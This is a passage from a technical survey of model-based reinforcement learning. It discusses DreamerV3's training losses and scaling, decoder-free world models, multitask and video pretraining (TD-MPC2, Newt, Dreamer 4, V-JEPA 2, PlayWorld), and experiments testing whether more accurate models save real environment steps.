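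The latent state z is discrete. In an early version it consisted of 32 variables with 32 possible values each, so it could carry at most 32 × 5 = 160 bits, while an uncompressed colour image of 64 by 64 pixels takes up 98,304 bits. The decoder also uses the memory h, which carries information from earlier steps, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the whole scene from z alone.

Training minimises the sum of three losses:

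total loss = prediction loss + dynamics loss + 0.1 × representation loss

The prediction loss measures how badly the model reconstructs the image and predicts the reward and the end of the episode. The dynamics and representation losses both measure the gap between the dynamics predictor's distribution for z and the encoder's. The dynamics loss moves the prediction towards the encoder's output, while the representation loss moves the encoder's output towards the prediction, so the encoder tends to drop details that the model can't predict. The representation loss has a small weight, so it changes the encoder only a little.

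The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Suppose z had ten variables with two values each, the encoder gave every variable probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the predictor gave 0.5 and 0.5. Each variable would contribute

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37

for a total of 3.7. If the predictor improved to 0.85 and 0.15, the total would fall to about 0.11.

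DreamerV3 stops reducing the gap once it is below 1, a technique called free bits. Without such a limit, the encoder might close the gap by giving every image the same z, which is perfectly predictable but contains no information. This failure is called collapse. The reconstruction loss also helps prevent it, because a decoder can't reconstruct different images from the same z.

Other design choices keep the losses stable across very different environments. The symlog function, sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1), compresses large numbers, so that 1,000 becomes 6.9 while 0.1 stays close to 0.1. For rewards, DreamerV3 uses a loss that doesn't depend on their size, which addresses the kind of imbalance that made MBPO's model fit the reward poorly on the humanoid task. The model also mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into its predictions for z. With 64 possible values, each gets a probability of at least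 1 in 6,400, which limits the overconfidence that large networks can develop on small datasets.

### Learning to act in latent rollouts

The actor and critic learn from imagined rollouts. Each rollout starts from the latent state of a real recorded moment and continues for 15 steps, with the actor choosing the actions and the world model predicting the next latent states and rewards. The rollouts take little compute because the model doesn't have to generate an image at each step.

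With a discount factor of 0.997, rewards about 333 steps ahead still matter, so 15 steps cover only a small part of what the agent needs to consider. The critic estimates the rest. The training target for each step combines the predicted reward with the value of what follows:

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ × [0.05 × vₜ₊₁ + 0.95 × Rₜ₊₁]

Here v is the critic's estimate, and c is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. At the end of the rollout, R is the critic's estimate. The critic learns to predict these targets, and the actor learns to prefer actions that lead to higher targets, with a small bonus for varied choices. The critic also trains on real recorded rewards, with a lower weight, so it depends less on the model.

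Like MBPO, DreamerV3 relies on short rollouts from recorded states, but it has no ensemble and no penalty for uncertain predictions.

### Larger networks that need fewer steps

Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 with 12, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 million parameters on Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with randomly generated worlds, and on one task from DMLab, a set of three-dimensional mazes and puzzles. They kept all other settings the same, including the learning rate. Scores rose with each increase in size, and larger networks needed fewer real steps to reach a given score, which is the opposite of what the third premise implies.

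They also varied the replay ratio, the number of recorded steps the agent trains on for each new step it collects. An update uses 16 sequences of 64 steps, or 1,024 steps, so a ratio of 32 means one update for every 32 new steps. Higher ratios further reduced the number of real steps needed. Both ways of saving real steps take more computing time.

The size and the ratio differ between the main benchmarks. In the table, each chosen action counts as one step:

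| Benchmark | Real steps | Parameters | Replay ratio | DreamerV3's score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMLab, 30 tasks | 25 million | 200 million | 32 | 71% of human level | IMPALA (model-free): 66% with ten times the steps |
| Atari, 57 games | 50 million | 200 million | 32 | median 830% of human level | MuZero: 693% |
| Atari 100k, 26 games | 100,000 | 200 million | 128 | mean 125%, median 49% | SimPLe: 33% and 13% |
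| Control from images, 20 tasks | 500,000 | 12 million | 512 | 786 out of 1,000 | DrQ-v2 (model-free): 705 |

The Atari 100k result is the hardest to reconcile with the premise, since the agent had 2,000 parameters for every real step. On the control tasks, however, the network with 12 million parameters performed as well as the one with 200 million, so Hafner and colleagues used the smaller one there.

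The size experiment is also limited evidence about dynamics models because it covered two tasks and all parts of the agent grew together. According to the forum post *Parameter Scaling Comes for RL, Maybe*, the world model holds about 90% of DreamerV3's parameters, but a larger actor or critic may still account for some of the gain. The latent state also grew, from 16 possible values per variable in the smallest network to 96 in the largest.

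A method can need fewer steps than other methods and still need many. In *Minecraft*, all ten DreamerV3 agents learned to find a diamond without human examples, which none of the other methods tested did. Learning took up to 100 million steps, or 58 days of continuous play, and the agents still succeeded in only 0.4% of episodes. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap report in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* that a successor, Dreamer 4, learned the task entirely from recordings.

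### The same games with fixed and growing data

Before the experiment on Crafter and DMLab, DreamerV3 was tested at different sizes on Breakout and MsPacman. According to the forum post, larger networks, up to 200 million parameters, learned faster and reached higher scores. Kim later found the opposite on the same two games with a fixed dataset.

One likely reason is that DreamerV3 keeps collecting data, which can correct the model errors that its policy learns to exploit. A better model also leads to a better policy, which reaches later stages of the game and collects more varied data for training the model.

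The losses probably help as well. The representation loss discourages the encoder from storing unpredictable detail, which a large network could otherwise memorise. An earlier version of the agent overfitted in simple environments when trained without free bits. Normalisation inside the network and limits on the size of each update also keep training stable. But regularisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Kim's networks had a weight penalty and early stopping, yet larger ones still did worse in six games, whereas DreamerV3 uses neither a weight penalty nor dropout.

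The two experiments also measured different things. Kim compared network sizes by prediction error, while Hafner and colleagues measured game scores. Because of objective mismatch, a larger network could overfit a little and still produce a better player.

Results on Atari 100k suggest that the amount of data matters. An earlier version of DreamerV3 used 18 million parameters on this benchmark and reached a mean of 112% and the same median of 49%. Among the games with scores from both versions, Kim found larger networks better in 11, and the score rose with 200 million parameters in nine of those. Kim found larger networks worse in six games, and the score fell in four of them: Amidar, Breakout, Gopher and Kangaroo. This is only weak evidence, because the new version had other changes, including an eightfold reduction in the replay ratio. One possible explanation is that collecting its own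 data protects a large network less when the agent can collect only 100,000 steps.

Whether a larger network helps also depends on the environment. According to the forum post, larger networks in DeepMind's Adaptive Agent project did better when they trained in varied three-dimensional worlds and worse when they trained only in a flat, empty room. Larger networks had also hurt earlier agents based on SAC and MuZero on some tasks, according to the post. Pearce (2025) found in *Scaling Laws for Pre-Training Agents and World Models* that the best size of a world model trained on fixed recordings depends heavily on the task and the architecture.

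### With and without a decoder

The main objection to DreamerV3's design is that reconstruction wastes capacity. In the corridor, the television covers 256 times as many pixels as the robot, so the decoder's loss depends far more on the television. *MuDreamer* (2024), an early version of Dreamer without reconstruction, points out that the pixel loss forces the model's hidden state to carry all the information in the observation. The representation loss removes only some of the excess, the part that is hard to predict. A television that repeats the same pattern every few seconds is easy to predict, so this loss does little to make the encoder leave it out.

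In practice, this waste has not kept DreamerV3 from scoring well on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomised levels and distracting visuals. Hafner and colleagues reported an average score of 66.0, compared with 64.9 for a model-free method tuned for such games, although they ran DreamerV3 only once per game.

DreamerV3 also learns its latent state mostly through reconstruction. In an experiment on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reconstruction loss or the reward and value losses from shaping that state, and performance dropped more when they blocked the reconstruction loss. TD-MPC2, which predicts a latent state without a decoder, matched DreamerV3 when the inputs were joint positions and velocities but fell behind when they were images, which also suggests that reconstruction helps.

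However, EfficientZero, which builds on MuZero and has no decoder, scored higher than DreamerV3 on Atari 100k, with a mean of 190% and a median of 109%. It also planned with a tree search and restarted games early to collect more varied data, so the difference may have little to do with the decoder.

Without a decoder, a model needs another way to prevent collapse, and recent versions of Dreamer use redundancy reduction. This method takes two sets of features that describe the same moment, such as one computed from the image and one from the model's state, and calculates the correlation between every feature in one set and every feature in the other. Training pushes the correlations between matching features towards 1 and all the others towards 0. A feature that is the same for every image can't correlate with anything, so it fails the first requirement, and duplicate features fail the second.

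*R2-Dreamer* (2026) uses this method without a decoder or data augmentation (training on shifted or otherwise altered copies of images). On 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and 50 robot manipulation tasks, it performed about as well on average as the other methods tested, including some with decoders. The manipulation tasks are a useful check because some involve small objects, which cover few pixels and so contribute little to a reconstruction loss.

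On Crafter, earlier models without reconstruction did worse than DreamerV3. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) closed this gap by training the model to predict a continuous, deterministic representation of the next observation as well as the discrete latent state. Removing the extra prediction brought the gap back.

These comparisons seldom isolate the effect of the decoder. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares DreamerV3's reconstruction with two variants that use redundancy reduction, in agents that explore without a task reward. The variants also differ in their additional predictors and loss weights, so the paper describes the experiment as a comparison of overall strategies, not a test of one loss.

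The published results show decoder-free models catching up with DreamerV3 but don't show them learning from fewer real steps. This may be partly because the standard control tasks have plain backgrounds, with little irrelevant detail to ignore. *Dreamer-CDP* predicts that decoder-free models will need less data in complex scenes with simple actions and rare rewards, but leaves finding and testing such environments to future work.

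## Training one model on many tasks or on video

A compressed latent state reduces what a model has to predict. Another way to afford a large network is to get most of its training data elsewhere, from other tasks or from ordinary video, so that the new task has to supply only a little. Reports of this kind of saving often mix three sorts of data. For a robot arm that has to learn to open a new type of drawer, they are:

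- steps the arm takes with the new drawer, which are what sample complexity normally counts
- recordings of robots doing other things, such as lifting cups, with the actions stored alongside the images
- video of people opening drawers, which shows how drawers move but contains no robot actions

Pretraining, which means training on the outside data before the new task begins, can cut the steps a new task needs almost to zero while increasing total robot time. If pretraining uses P steps and lowers the steps each new task needs from N to n, it saves steps overall only after more than P/(N − n) new tasks. For example, if it lowers the need from 1 million steps to 200,000, it takes 13 tasks to make up for 10 million steps of pretraining and 682 tasks to make up for 545 million.

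### One network for 80 tasks

In *TD-MPC2*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) trained single networks on 80 simulated tasks, made up of 50 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark and 30 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Their world model has no decoder. An encoder turns the observation into a latent state, and four other networks use that state to predict the next latent state, the reward, the value and a good action. Training moves the predicted next latent state towards the encoder's output for the real next observation, and fits the rewards and values at the same time.

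The agent plans its actions much as PETS does, but in the latent space. Some of the candidate action sequences come from the network that suggests actions, and each sequence's score includes the estimated value of the state where it ends.

The 80 tasks involve bodies with different numbers of joints, so TD-MPC2 pads shorter observation and action lists with zeros and ignores the unused actions. It also learns a task embedding, a short list of numbers for each task, which all five networks take as an extra input.

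Enlarging the original TD-MPC and its dataset often lowered its performance. Overfitting to a small dataset probably wasn't the reason, since the data grew along with the network. The original TD-MPC's gradients (the values used to update the weights) sometimes exploded. TD-MPC2 prevents this mainly by splitting the latent state into groups of numbers and normalizing each group so that its entries are positive and add up to 1.

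Hansen and colleagues trained the networks on 545 million transitions from the stored experience of 240 agents, each of which had learned a single task. The score in the table averages success rates and returns on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Parameters | Score | Days of training on one graphics card |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 16.0 | 3.7 |
| 5 million | 49.5 | 4.2 |
| 19 million | 57.1 | 5.3 |
| 48 million | 68.0 | 12 |
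| 317 million | 70.6 | 33 |

About 60% of the rise came with the first step, from 1 to 5 million parameters. The last step added 2.6 points, while a straight line fitted to all five scores against the logarithm of model size predicts a gain of about 17. Hansen and colleagues nevertheless interpret the scores as growing roughly with the logarithm of model size, with no sign of levelling off.

Even the largest network had only about 0.6 parameters per transition, compared with 2,000 per real step for DreamerV3 on Atari 100k. The dataset contained 6.8 million transitions per task on average, 68 times the Atari 100k limit. The table therefore shows that a large network is useful when data are plentiful, which the 2020 survey did not dispute.

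### New tasks for an old model

The more relevant test is how quickly such a network learns a new task. Hansen and colleagues trained a 19-million-parameter model on 70 of the tasks, then continued training it separately on each of ten others, with no stored experience of the new task. After 20,000 steps (20 episodes in the Control Suite or 100 in Meta-World), it performed about twice as well as an agent trained from scratch. They call the result exploratory.

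The embeddings of tasks with the same body or the same objects were closer together than those of tasks with the same goal, which suggests that knowledge of the dynamics carries over between tasks. For example, an agent that can walk backwards has already learned a good deal about how its legs respond, and this also applies to running forwards, even though the reward is different.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention*, built a method called MACR on this observation. It starts from TD-MPC2 models trained on 70 tasks and learns ten new ones together, with 100,000 steps for each:

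1. Explore each new task briefly with random actions.
2. Find the old task embedding with which the model best predicts the resulting transitions, and start the encoder and dynamics network from it.
3. Find the embedding with which the model best predicts the rewards and values, and start the other three networks from that one.
4. Train on all ten tasks at once.

For the walker's running task, the search picked the dynamics of walking backwards and the rewards of running backwards. For the arm's bin-picking task, it combined the dynamics of pulling a coffee cup with the rewards of pressing a handle. The average score on the new tasks was 73 out of 100 with the search and 67 without it, though the margins of error overlap. The hopping task remained hard because the original model was poor at hopping, scoring 0.47 out of 1 for standing and 0.22 for hopping backwards.

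Continued training also reduces performance on earlier tasks. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model kept only about 35% of its average score on the 70 old tasks. Mixing in old recordings raised this to 42%. Penalising changes to the most important weights raised it to 86%, but the model then learned the new tasks poorly. MACR kept 93.5% by training the adapted network to reproduce the original network's outputs on a small set of stored recordings, and by letting training recombine only the existing directions in each weight matrix. Shen and colleagues also found that enlarging the network from 5 to 19 million parameters raised the average score over all 80 tasks from 45.1 to 49.7 with the same number of steps.

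Transfer between less closely related tasks is uneven. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) compares one world model trained on 26 Atari games with 26 single-game agents. The shared model had a higher mean score but a lower median, so it did much better than the single-game agents in some games but worse in a typical one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Mixture-of-World Models*, argue that an undivided network struggles to learn very different dynamics from images, so they use separate modules for different tasks. Kim's joint Atari model was less accurate than a single-game network of the same size, which is consistent with their argument.

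### Two hundred tasks, with and without planning

*Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) extends the approach to online training. Its agent, Newt, learns 200 tasks from ten families, including robot arms, walking bodies and arcade games. Newt takes a written description of each task as input, so new tasks don't need to be assigned an embedding. Training takes 100 million steps in total, or 500,000 per task.

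Hansen and colleagues pretrain every part of Newt's world model on 10 to 40 demonstrations of each task, and later draw half of every training batch from the same demonstrations. At first, planning with the pretrained model worked worse than following the pretrained policy, because the value estimates were still inaccurate. They therefore bias the planner towards the policy and remove the bias over the first 12% of training. Newt learned faster than the other methods they tested and adapted quickly to unseen tasks.

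The demonstrations came from TD-MPC2 agents that had each learned a single task. The 100 million steps exclude the experience those agents needed, so the count understates the total needed to train one agent that can do 200 tasks.

Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, questioned whether the planning contributes much. They trained MR.Q, an agent that learns to predict its next latent state and reward but never plans or practises with the predictions, using them only to shape the features from which it estimates values. On the 200 tasks, with 10 million steps instead of 100 million, MR.Q learned faster than Newt, but the two finished at about the same level.

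They then fine-tuned both agents on each of 28 tasks that neither had seen:

| Steps on the new task | MR.Q | Newt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 100,000 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 200,000 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

MR.Q did better than Newt on 17 of the 28. The shorter training budget may have hurt Newt, which its designers trained for ten times as long. A plain model-free agent without predictive training also matched or beat Newt in the four task families with results for all three. Still, the results weaken the case that multitask transfer is a benefit of planning in a model. The transfer may come mostly from the features that a network acquires by learning to predict.

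In a smaller experiment, Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained PPO with four network sizes on the half-cheetah and the humanoid. Larger networks helped little or not at all, and sometimes did worse on the half-cheetah. Adding predictive training improved PPO at every size. This fits the earlier point that prediction supplies many more targets per step than rewards do.

### *Minecraft* from recordings

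Dreamer 4 replaces interaction with recordings altogether. Hafner and colleagues trained it on 2,541 hours of *Minecraft* that paid players had recorded together with their mouse and keyboard actions. The world model has 2 billion parameters, of which 400 million compress the video frames and 1.6 billion predict the dynamics. Training has three stages:

1. Learn to compress the frames and to predict the next compressed frame from the earlier ones and the actions.
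2. Add outputs that imitate the players' actions and predict rewards for 20 subtasks, such as crafting a particular tool.
3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning inside the frozen world model, with a penalty for straying far from the imitation policy.

They then ran the agent for 1,000 hour-long episodes in new worlds. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in 0.7%. The best agent without a world model, which imitated the players with the help of a pretrained vision and language model, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Practising inside the model helped more with items that were harder to reach.

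At 20 frames per second, the recordings Dreamer 4 learned from contain about 183 million frames. DreamerV3, which Hafner and colleagues trained from scratch in the game, used up to 100 million steps. Dreamer 4 therefore learned from at least as much experience, though the comparison is rough because DreamerV3 worked with small images and simplified crafting commands. Others had already collected Dreamer 4's experience, so no half-trained agent had to act in the game. Dreamer 4 did use less experience than VPT, an earlier agent that learned from the same recordings plus 270,000 hours of web video and needed a further 194,000 hours of play to find diamonds.

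Every hour in that result came with recorded actions. Hafner and colleagues tested the use of unlabelled video separately. They gave the model all 2,541 hours of video but the actions for only part of it, and put a learned placeholder wherever the actions were missing. Without the actions, the model can still learn that a block falls apart after enough blows. It needs the labelled part to learn which mouse button strikes the block. They measured how closely the model's predictions matched real video 16 steps ahead, on a scale where 0% is a model that saw no actions and 100% is a model that saw all of them:

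| Hours with actions | Pixel accuracy (PSNR) | Structural similarity (SSIM) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 75% |
| 100 | 85% | 100% |

So 4% of the labels gave most of the benefit. In another test, the model had action labels only for the game's ordinary landscape, plus unlabelled video of its two other worlds, which look quite different. It still reached 76% and 80% in those worlds. Without that video in training, its predictions there were poor.

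These tests measure only prediction. Hafner and colleagues did not train an agent in the models that had few labels, and a small loss of pixel accuracy might matter a lot if it occurs when a tool breaks. The unlabelled video was also ideal because it showed the same game from the same viewpoint, recorded by the same players. The researchers leave training on general internet video to future work.

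### A million hours of video and 62 hours of robot data

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained an encoder with up to 1 billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and trained the encoder, together with a small predictor, to fill in the encoder's own features for the hidden parts. Like other models without a decoder, V-JEPA 2 can ignore unpredictable details.

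They then froze the encoder and trained a second network, with about 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people controlled remotely. This network predicts the features of the next frame from the current features and a movement of the arm's hand. At four frames per second, 62 hours is about 0.9 million frames, so the network had more than 300 parameters for every frame of robot data. But each frame supplies about 360,000 numbers to predict, and the frozen encoder already provided the visual features.

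To act, the system receives a picture of the goal and uses the same kind of search as PETS to find the movements whose predicted features are closest to the picture's. Assran and colleagues ran it on arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data, without collecting any data there. The table gives averages over the two laboratories, with ten trials per task in each. Octo is a policy trained by imitation on more than a million robot recordings and then on the full set that the 62 hours came from.

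| Task | V-JEPA 2's robot model | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 65% / 25% | 15% / 0% |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 75% / 75% | 15% / 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 80% / 65% | 15% / 10% |

For pick-and-place tasks, the system also had pictures of two intermediate stages. Without them, the plans would have had to be much longer, and errors build up over long rollouts.

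More video alone is not enough for good robot control. Cosmos, a model that generates video, had trained on 20 million hours, about 20 times as much as V-JEPA 2. After further training on the same robot data, it moved the hand to a position in 80% of trials but never picked up and placed an object. Part of the reason may be that Cosmos was slower and searched fewer actions. It took four minutes to choose an action with 80 candidates per round of search, while V-JEPA 2's model took 16 seconds with 800. These comparisons are between whole systems, and none includes an identical robot model trained without the video, so they don't show how many hours of robot data the video replaced.

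*The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested a range of pre-trained image encoders in model-based agents. Agents that used them needed as many samples as agents that learned to see from scratch, and generalised no better to unfamiliar conditions. This is surprising because such encoders do help model-free agents. One possible explanation is that a model-based agent already gets a rich training signal from predicting what comes next, so it gains less from a pre-trained encoder. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion on generalisation, as its title indicates.

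### Thirty hours of a robot playing

Outside data may fail to help because it leaves out relevant events. People who demonstrate a task mostly succeed, so their demonstrations contain few dropped cups. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei et al., 2026) instead had a robot arm collect its own data. One AI model proposed a task based on what was on the table, such as pushing or stacking an object, and a second model attempted it. Rewording the instructions made the robot's behaviour more varied. Simple limits on its movements let it run unsupervised for up to eight hours, including overnight.

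The researchers started with a video model already trained on general video and a large collection of robot recordings, and trained it further on different data from their own laboratory. They compared predicted and real video for six kinds of event using LPIPS, an error measure that estimates how different two images look to a person. Lower scores are better.

| Event | Human demonstrations, 6 hours | Robot play, 6 hours | Robot play, 30 hours |
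|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.084 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| Missed grasp | 0.080 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| Object slides | 0.090 | 0.077 | 0.073 |
| Object slips | 0.090 | 0.078 | 0.072 |
| Object deforms | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Collision | 0.086 | 0.074 | 0.076 |

Yin and colleagues emphasise that robot play kept improving the model up to 30 hours, while models trained on human data improved only marginally as the amount grew. However, the comparison included only six hours of each kind of human data, so this slight improvement was measured over a much shorter range. In the table, the source of the data also mattered more than the amount, except for predicting successes. For the other five kinds of event, switching from six hours of demonstrations to six hours of play cut the error by 8 to 18%. Another 24 hours of play cut it by a further 3 to 8% on four of them, but the error on collisions rose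 slightly.

Better coverage also made the model more useful. Yin and colleagues ran 18 policies both on the real arm and in the model, and the success rates agreed closely (correlation 0.88). Models trained on human data often showed a grasp succeeding when the real one had missed. Policies that practised in the model trained on demonstrations learned to exploit these false successes, and in some cases their real success rates fell. Practice in the model trained on play raised real success rates by up to 65%, starting from policies trained on fewer than ten demonstrations.

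Varied training data did not guarantee a good model. Yin and colleagues also asked people to play freely with the objects, and the model trained on this data was the worst at predicting how policies would perform. They suspect that people moved the arm in ways that no policy would. But the robot's own play came from a policy of the same general kind as the ones being tested.

Training on more kinds of objects also improved the model's predictions for objects it had never seen. The error on unseen fruit fell from 0.099 to 0.079 with a third of the available training objects and to 0.071 with all of them, so the first third gave about 70% of the improvement.

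### Who pays for the data

The table sorts the data behind these results into the three kinds. For Hansen and Wang's video model, it gives the runs used to adapt to an unfamiliar environment.

| Method | Data from the new task or setting | Earlier data with actions | Video without actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 20,000 steps | recordings of 70 tasks, from a collection of 545 million transitions for 80 | none |
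| MR.Q | 200,000 steps | 10 million steps on 200 tasks | none |
| Hansen and Wang | 50 runs | 260 runs of each of 200 tasks | none |
| Dreamer 4 (diamonds) | none | 2,541 hours of the same game | none |
| V-JEPA 2's robot model | none | under 62 hours | over 1 million hours |
| PlayWorld | 30 hours of play | a large set of robot recordings | general video |

Pretraining lowers sample complexity in the first two rows if only steps on the new task count. TD-MPC2's data came from agents that had learned each task separately in the ordinary way, so pretraining came on top of the steps those agents had taken and did not reduce them. Under the assumptions at the start of this section, it would take almost 700 new tasks to recover those 545 million steps. Recovering MR.Q's 10 million would take far fewer.

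Collecting data outside the target task can still be worthwhile. Simulated steps take only computing time, and internet video already exists. A laboratory can download another laboratory's recordings for free, although making them caused wear on the robots. A robot that plays overnight uses robot time but very little of a person's time, and its 30 hours of data can be reused for every later task with the same objects.

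The amount of new data that pretraining saves depends most on whether the old data contain the dynamics of the new task. Pretraining saves the most when the body is the same and only the goal changes, as with the walker that could already walk backwards. When the new task involves contacts or movements missing from the recordings, the agent has to collect that data itself, so pretraining saves little.

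Sample counts also leave out some of the work of using a model in a new setting. V-JEPA 2's robot model needed no training data from the new laboratories, but it is sensitive to camera position because it must infer from the image alone which way the arm will move. Assran and colleagues manually tried several camera positions before they found one that worked well for all their experiments.

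## Whether a more accurate model would save more samples

Ensembles, latent states and pretraining are meant to make a model more accurate without extra steps on the new task. Better accuracy saves real steps only if model errors limit the agent. Researchers have tested this by replacing the learned model with stored experience or with the true dynamics. They have also built model-free agents with networks as large as many world models, and some of these agents need few samples too.

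### Stored experience as a rival

In 2019, Kaiser and colleagues reported that SimPLe, whose policy learns only inside a model of the game, did better than Rainbow, a model-free agent that adds several improvements to DQN. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) explained that this was surprising because Rainbow already has something close to a model.

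Like DQN, Rainbow keeps past transitions in a replay buffer and trains on them repeatedly. For each stored state and action, the buffer holds the reward and next state that actually followed. In a deterministic game, a learned model can at best predict the same reward and next state for the same state and action. The model has an advantage only when the agent needs predictions about something it hasn't done, such as taking a different action or reaching a state further ahead.

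Rainbow's standard settings suit a run of 50 million steps. van Hasselt and colleagues adapted them to 100,000:

- The agent updated its network after every step instead of every fourth step.
- It started learning after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000.
- Each update used the real rewards from the next 20 steps instead of the next three.

They also used a smaller network and a higher learning rate. The agent trained on 3.2 million replayed transitions, about a fifth of the 15.2 million that SimPLe generated. It matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps and finished about 25% higher. The table shows some of the largest differences, with scores scaled so that 0% is random play and 100% is human level.

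| Game | SimPLe | Rainbow with more replay |
|---|---|---|
| Road Runner | 66% | 122% |
| James Bond | 35% | 100% |
| Hero | 1% | 20% |
| Krull | 276% | 117% |
| Crazy Climber | 116% | 22% |
| Boxing | 75% | 1% |
| Pong | 73% | 4% |

Rainbow scored higher in 16 of the 26 games listed (the paper's text gives 17). It also had the higher median score, but SimPLe had the higher mean, 36% to Rainbow's 29%, because it did much better in a few games. Replay was therefore a strong alternative to the model, though it didn't match the model's gains in every game.

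Extra training on old data accounted for much of Rainbow's improvement. When van Hasselt and colleagues went back to one update every four steps, scores fell sharply. Making each batch four times as large didn't make up for this, even though the agent then replayed as many transitions as it had with more frequent updates.

Rainbow used each sample about 32 times on average, which undercuts part of the survey's first premise, the assumption that a model-free method uses each sample only once.

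### Learning can fail with a perfect model

Training on a model's predictions can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Van Hasselt and colleagues illustrate this with two states. The agent estimates the value of state 1 as w and the value of state 2 as 2w. All rewards are zero, so the correct answer is w = 0. From either state, the next state is equally likely to be 1 or 2.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the average target for both states is 0.99 × 1.5w = 1.485w. For a positive w, this is above the estimate for state 1 and below the estimate for state 2, so updating state 1 raises w and updating state 2 lowers it. An update to state 2 changes w about twice as much, so w shrinks to zero if the agent updates both states equally often. If it updates state 1 more than about 68% of the time, w grows without limit, even though every prediction is correct.

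The agent fails because it trains on a different mix of states from the one the dynamics produce. Replaying whole episodes evenly avoids this, since the starting states and the transitions come from the same experience. A learned model that starts from stored states lacks this protection. Van Hasselt and colleagues add that training can diverge but won't necessarily, and SimPLe evidently learned without diverging.

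Models are probably more useful for choosing actions than for generating data to train a policy. In a small grid of four rooms, an agent that searched further ahead in its model before each move needed fewer steps to learn. If the model predicts a shortcut that doesn't exist, the agent tries it, hits a wall and collects the data that corrects the error. A policy trained on the same false prediction learns something wrong.

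### Replacing the model with the true dynamics

The most direct test is to give the agent a model that makes no errors. Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues did this in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) by letting the agent query the simulator itself. They extended the study in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (2024).

Value expansion uses a model to improve value estimates, without adding imagined transitions to the training data. An ordinary method estimates the return from a state with its value network. Value expansion instead follows the current policy in the model for H steps, adds up the predicted rewards and uses the value network only for what comes after:

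Qᴴ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹rH₋₁ + γᴴV(sH)

Here V(sH) is the estimated value of the last predicted state. The agent can use this sum as a target for training the value network, called critic expansion, or as the quantity the policy is trained to maximise, called actor expansion. Both methods in the study build on SAC and keep its bonus for varied actions at every horizon, though the formula above omits the bonus for simplicity. With H = 0, both are ordinary SAC.

 

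Palenicek and colleagues tried horizons of 0, 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 30 steps on five simulated control tasks: an inverted pendulum, the cart-pole swing-up, the hopper, the walker and the half-cheetah. They tested each horizon with both the true simulator and a learned ensemble similar to the one in PETS, and ran every combination nine times.

With critic expansion, the first few steps helped, but the gain shrank with each added step and had mostly disappeared by five. Even with the true simulator, the best final performance was only about 20% above SAC's, and the learned model did almost as well on most tasks. With actor expansion, perfect predictions gave no gain in final performance, and learning was slightly faster with the learned model.

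Retrace, a model-free method, did about as well as critic expansion with a learned model. It adds up real rewards from stored sequences and gives less weight to actions the current policy would be unlikely to take. It ran up to 15 times faster than critic expansion with a five-step horizon. The 2024 article also tested DQN on four simplified Atari games, where looking up to ten steps ahead in the true game didn't help.

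The researchers looked for the cause:

- **Value targets.** The average target hardly changed with the horizon, which suggests that the value network already estimated average returns well. The targets did become noisier, but a deterministic policy and averaging over several rollouts both left the results much the same.
- **Gradients.** Actor expansion has to trace the effect of each action through the whole rollout. On the half-cheetah these calculations became unstable at three steps with the true simulator, and at 20 with the learned model. This explains some of the failures of actor expansion, but critic expansion had no such problem.
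- **Discount factor.** Changing it on the inverted pendulum made no difference to the pattern.

They ruled out several explanations for critic expansion without finding the full cause. A short horizon also limits how much the model can contribute. With a discount factor of 0.99 and equal rewards at every step, the first five steps account for only 5% of the return and the first 30 for 26%. The value network has to estimate the rest, however accurate the model is.

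### How far the result carries

Palenicek and colleagues deliberately excluded methods that train on imagined transitions as if they were real, such as MBPO. For those methods, a perfect model would be equivalent to unlimited real experience, so accuracy can clearly matter. The same is true of DreamerV3, whose policy trains in imagination. But greater accuracy doesn't always help. When Sims and colleagues gave offline agents the true simulator, many scores collapsed because the short rollouts left some values untrained.

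A planner compares the predicted results of different actions, so a prediction error can immediately change which action it chooses. But perfect predictions don't remove the limits of the search or the planning horizon. Nagabandi and colleagues' hopper stopped improving because planning for speed over a short horizon didn't keep it upright, and more accurate predictions might not have fixed this.

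The result is therefore strongest for methods that use a model only to refine value estimates. It also compares a good learned model with a perfect one, so it doesn't show that a poor model is harmless.

### Large networks without a model

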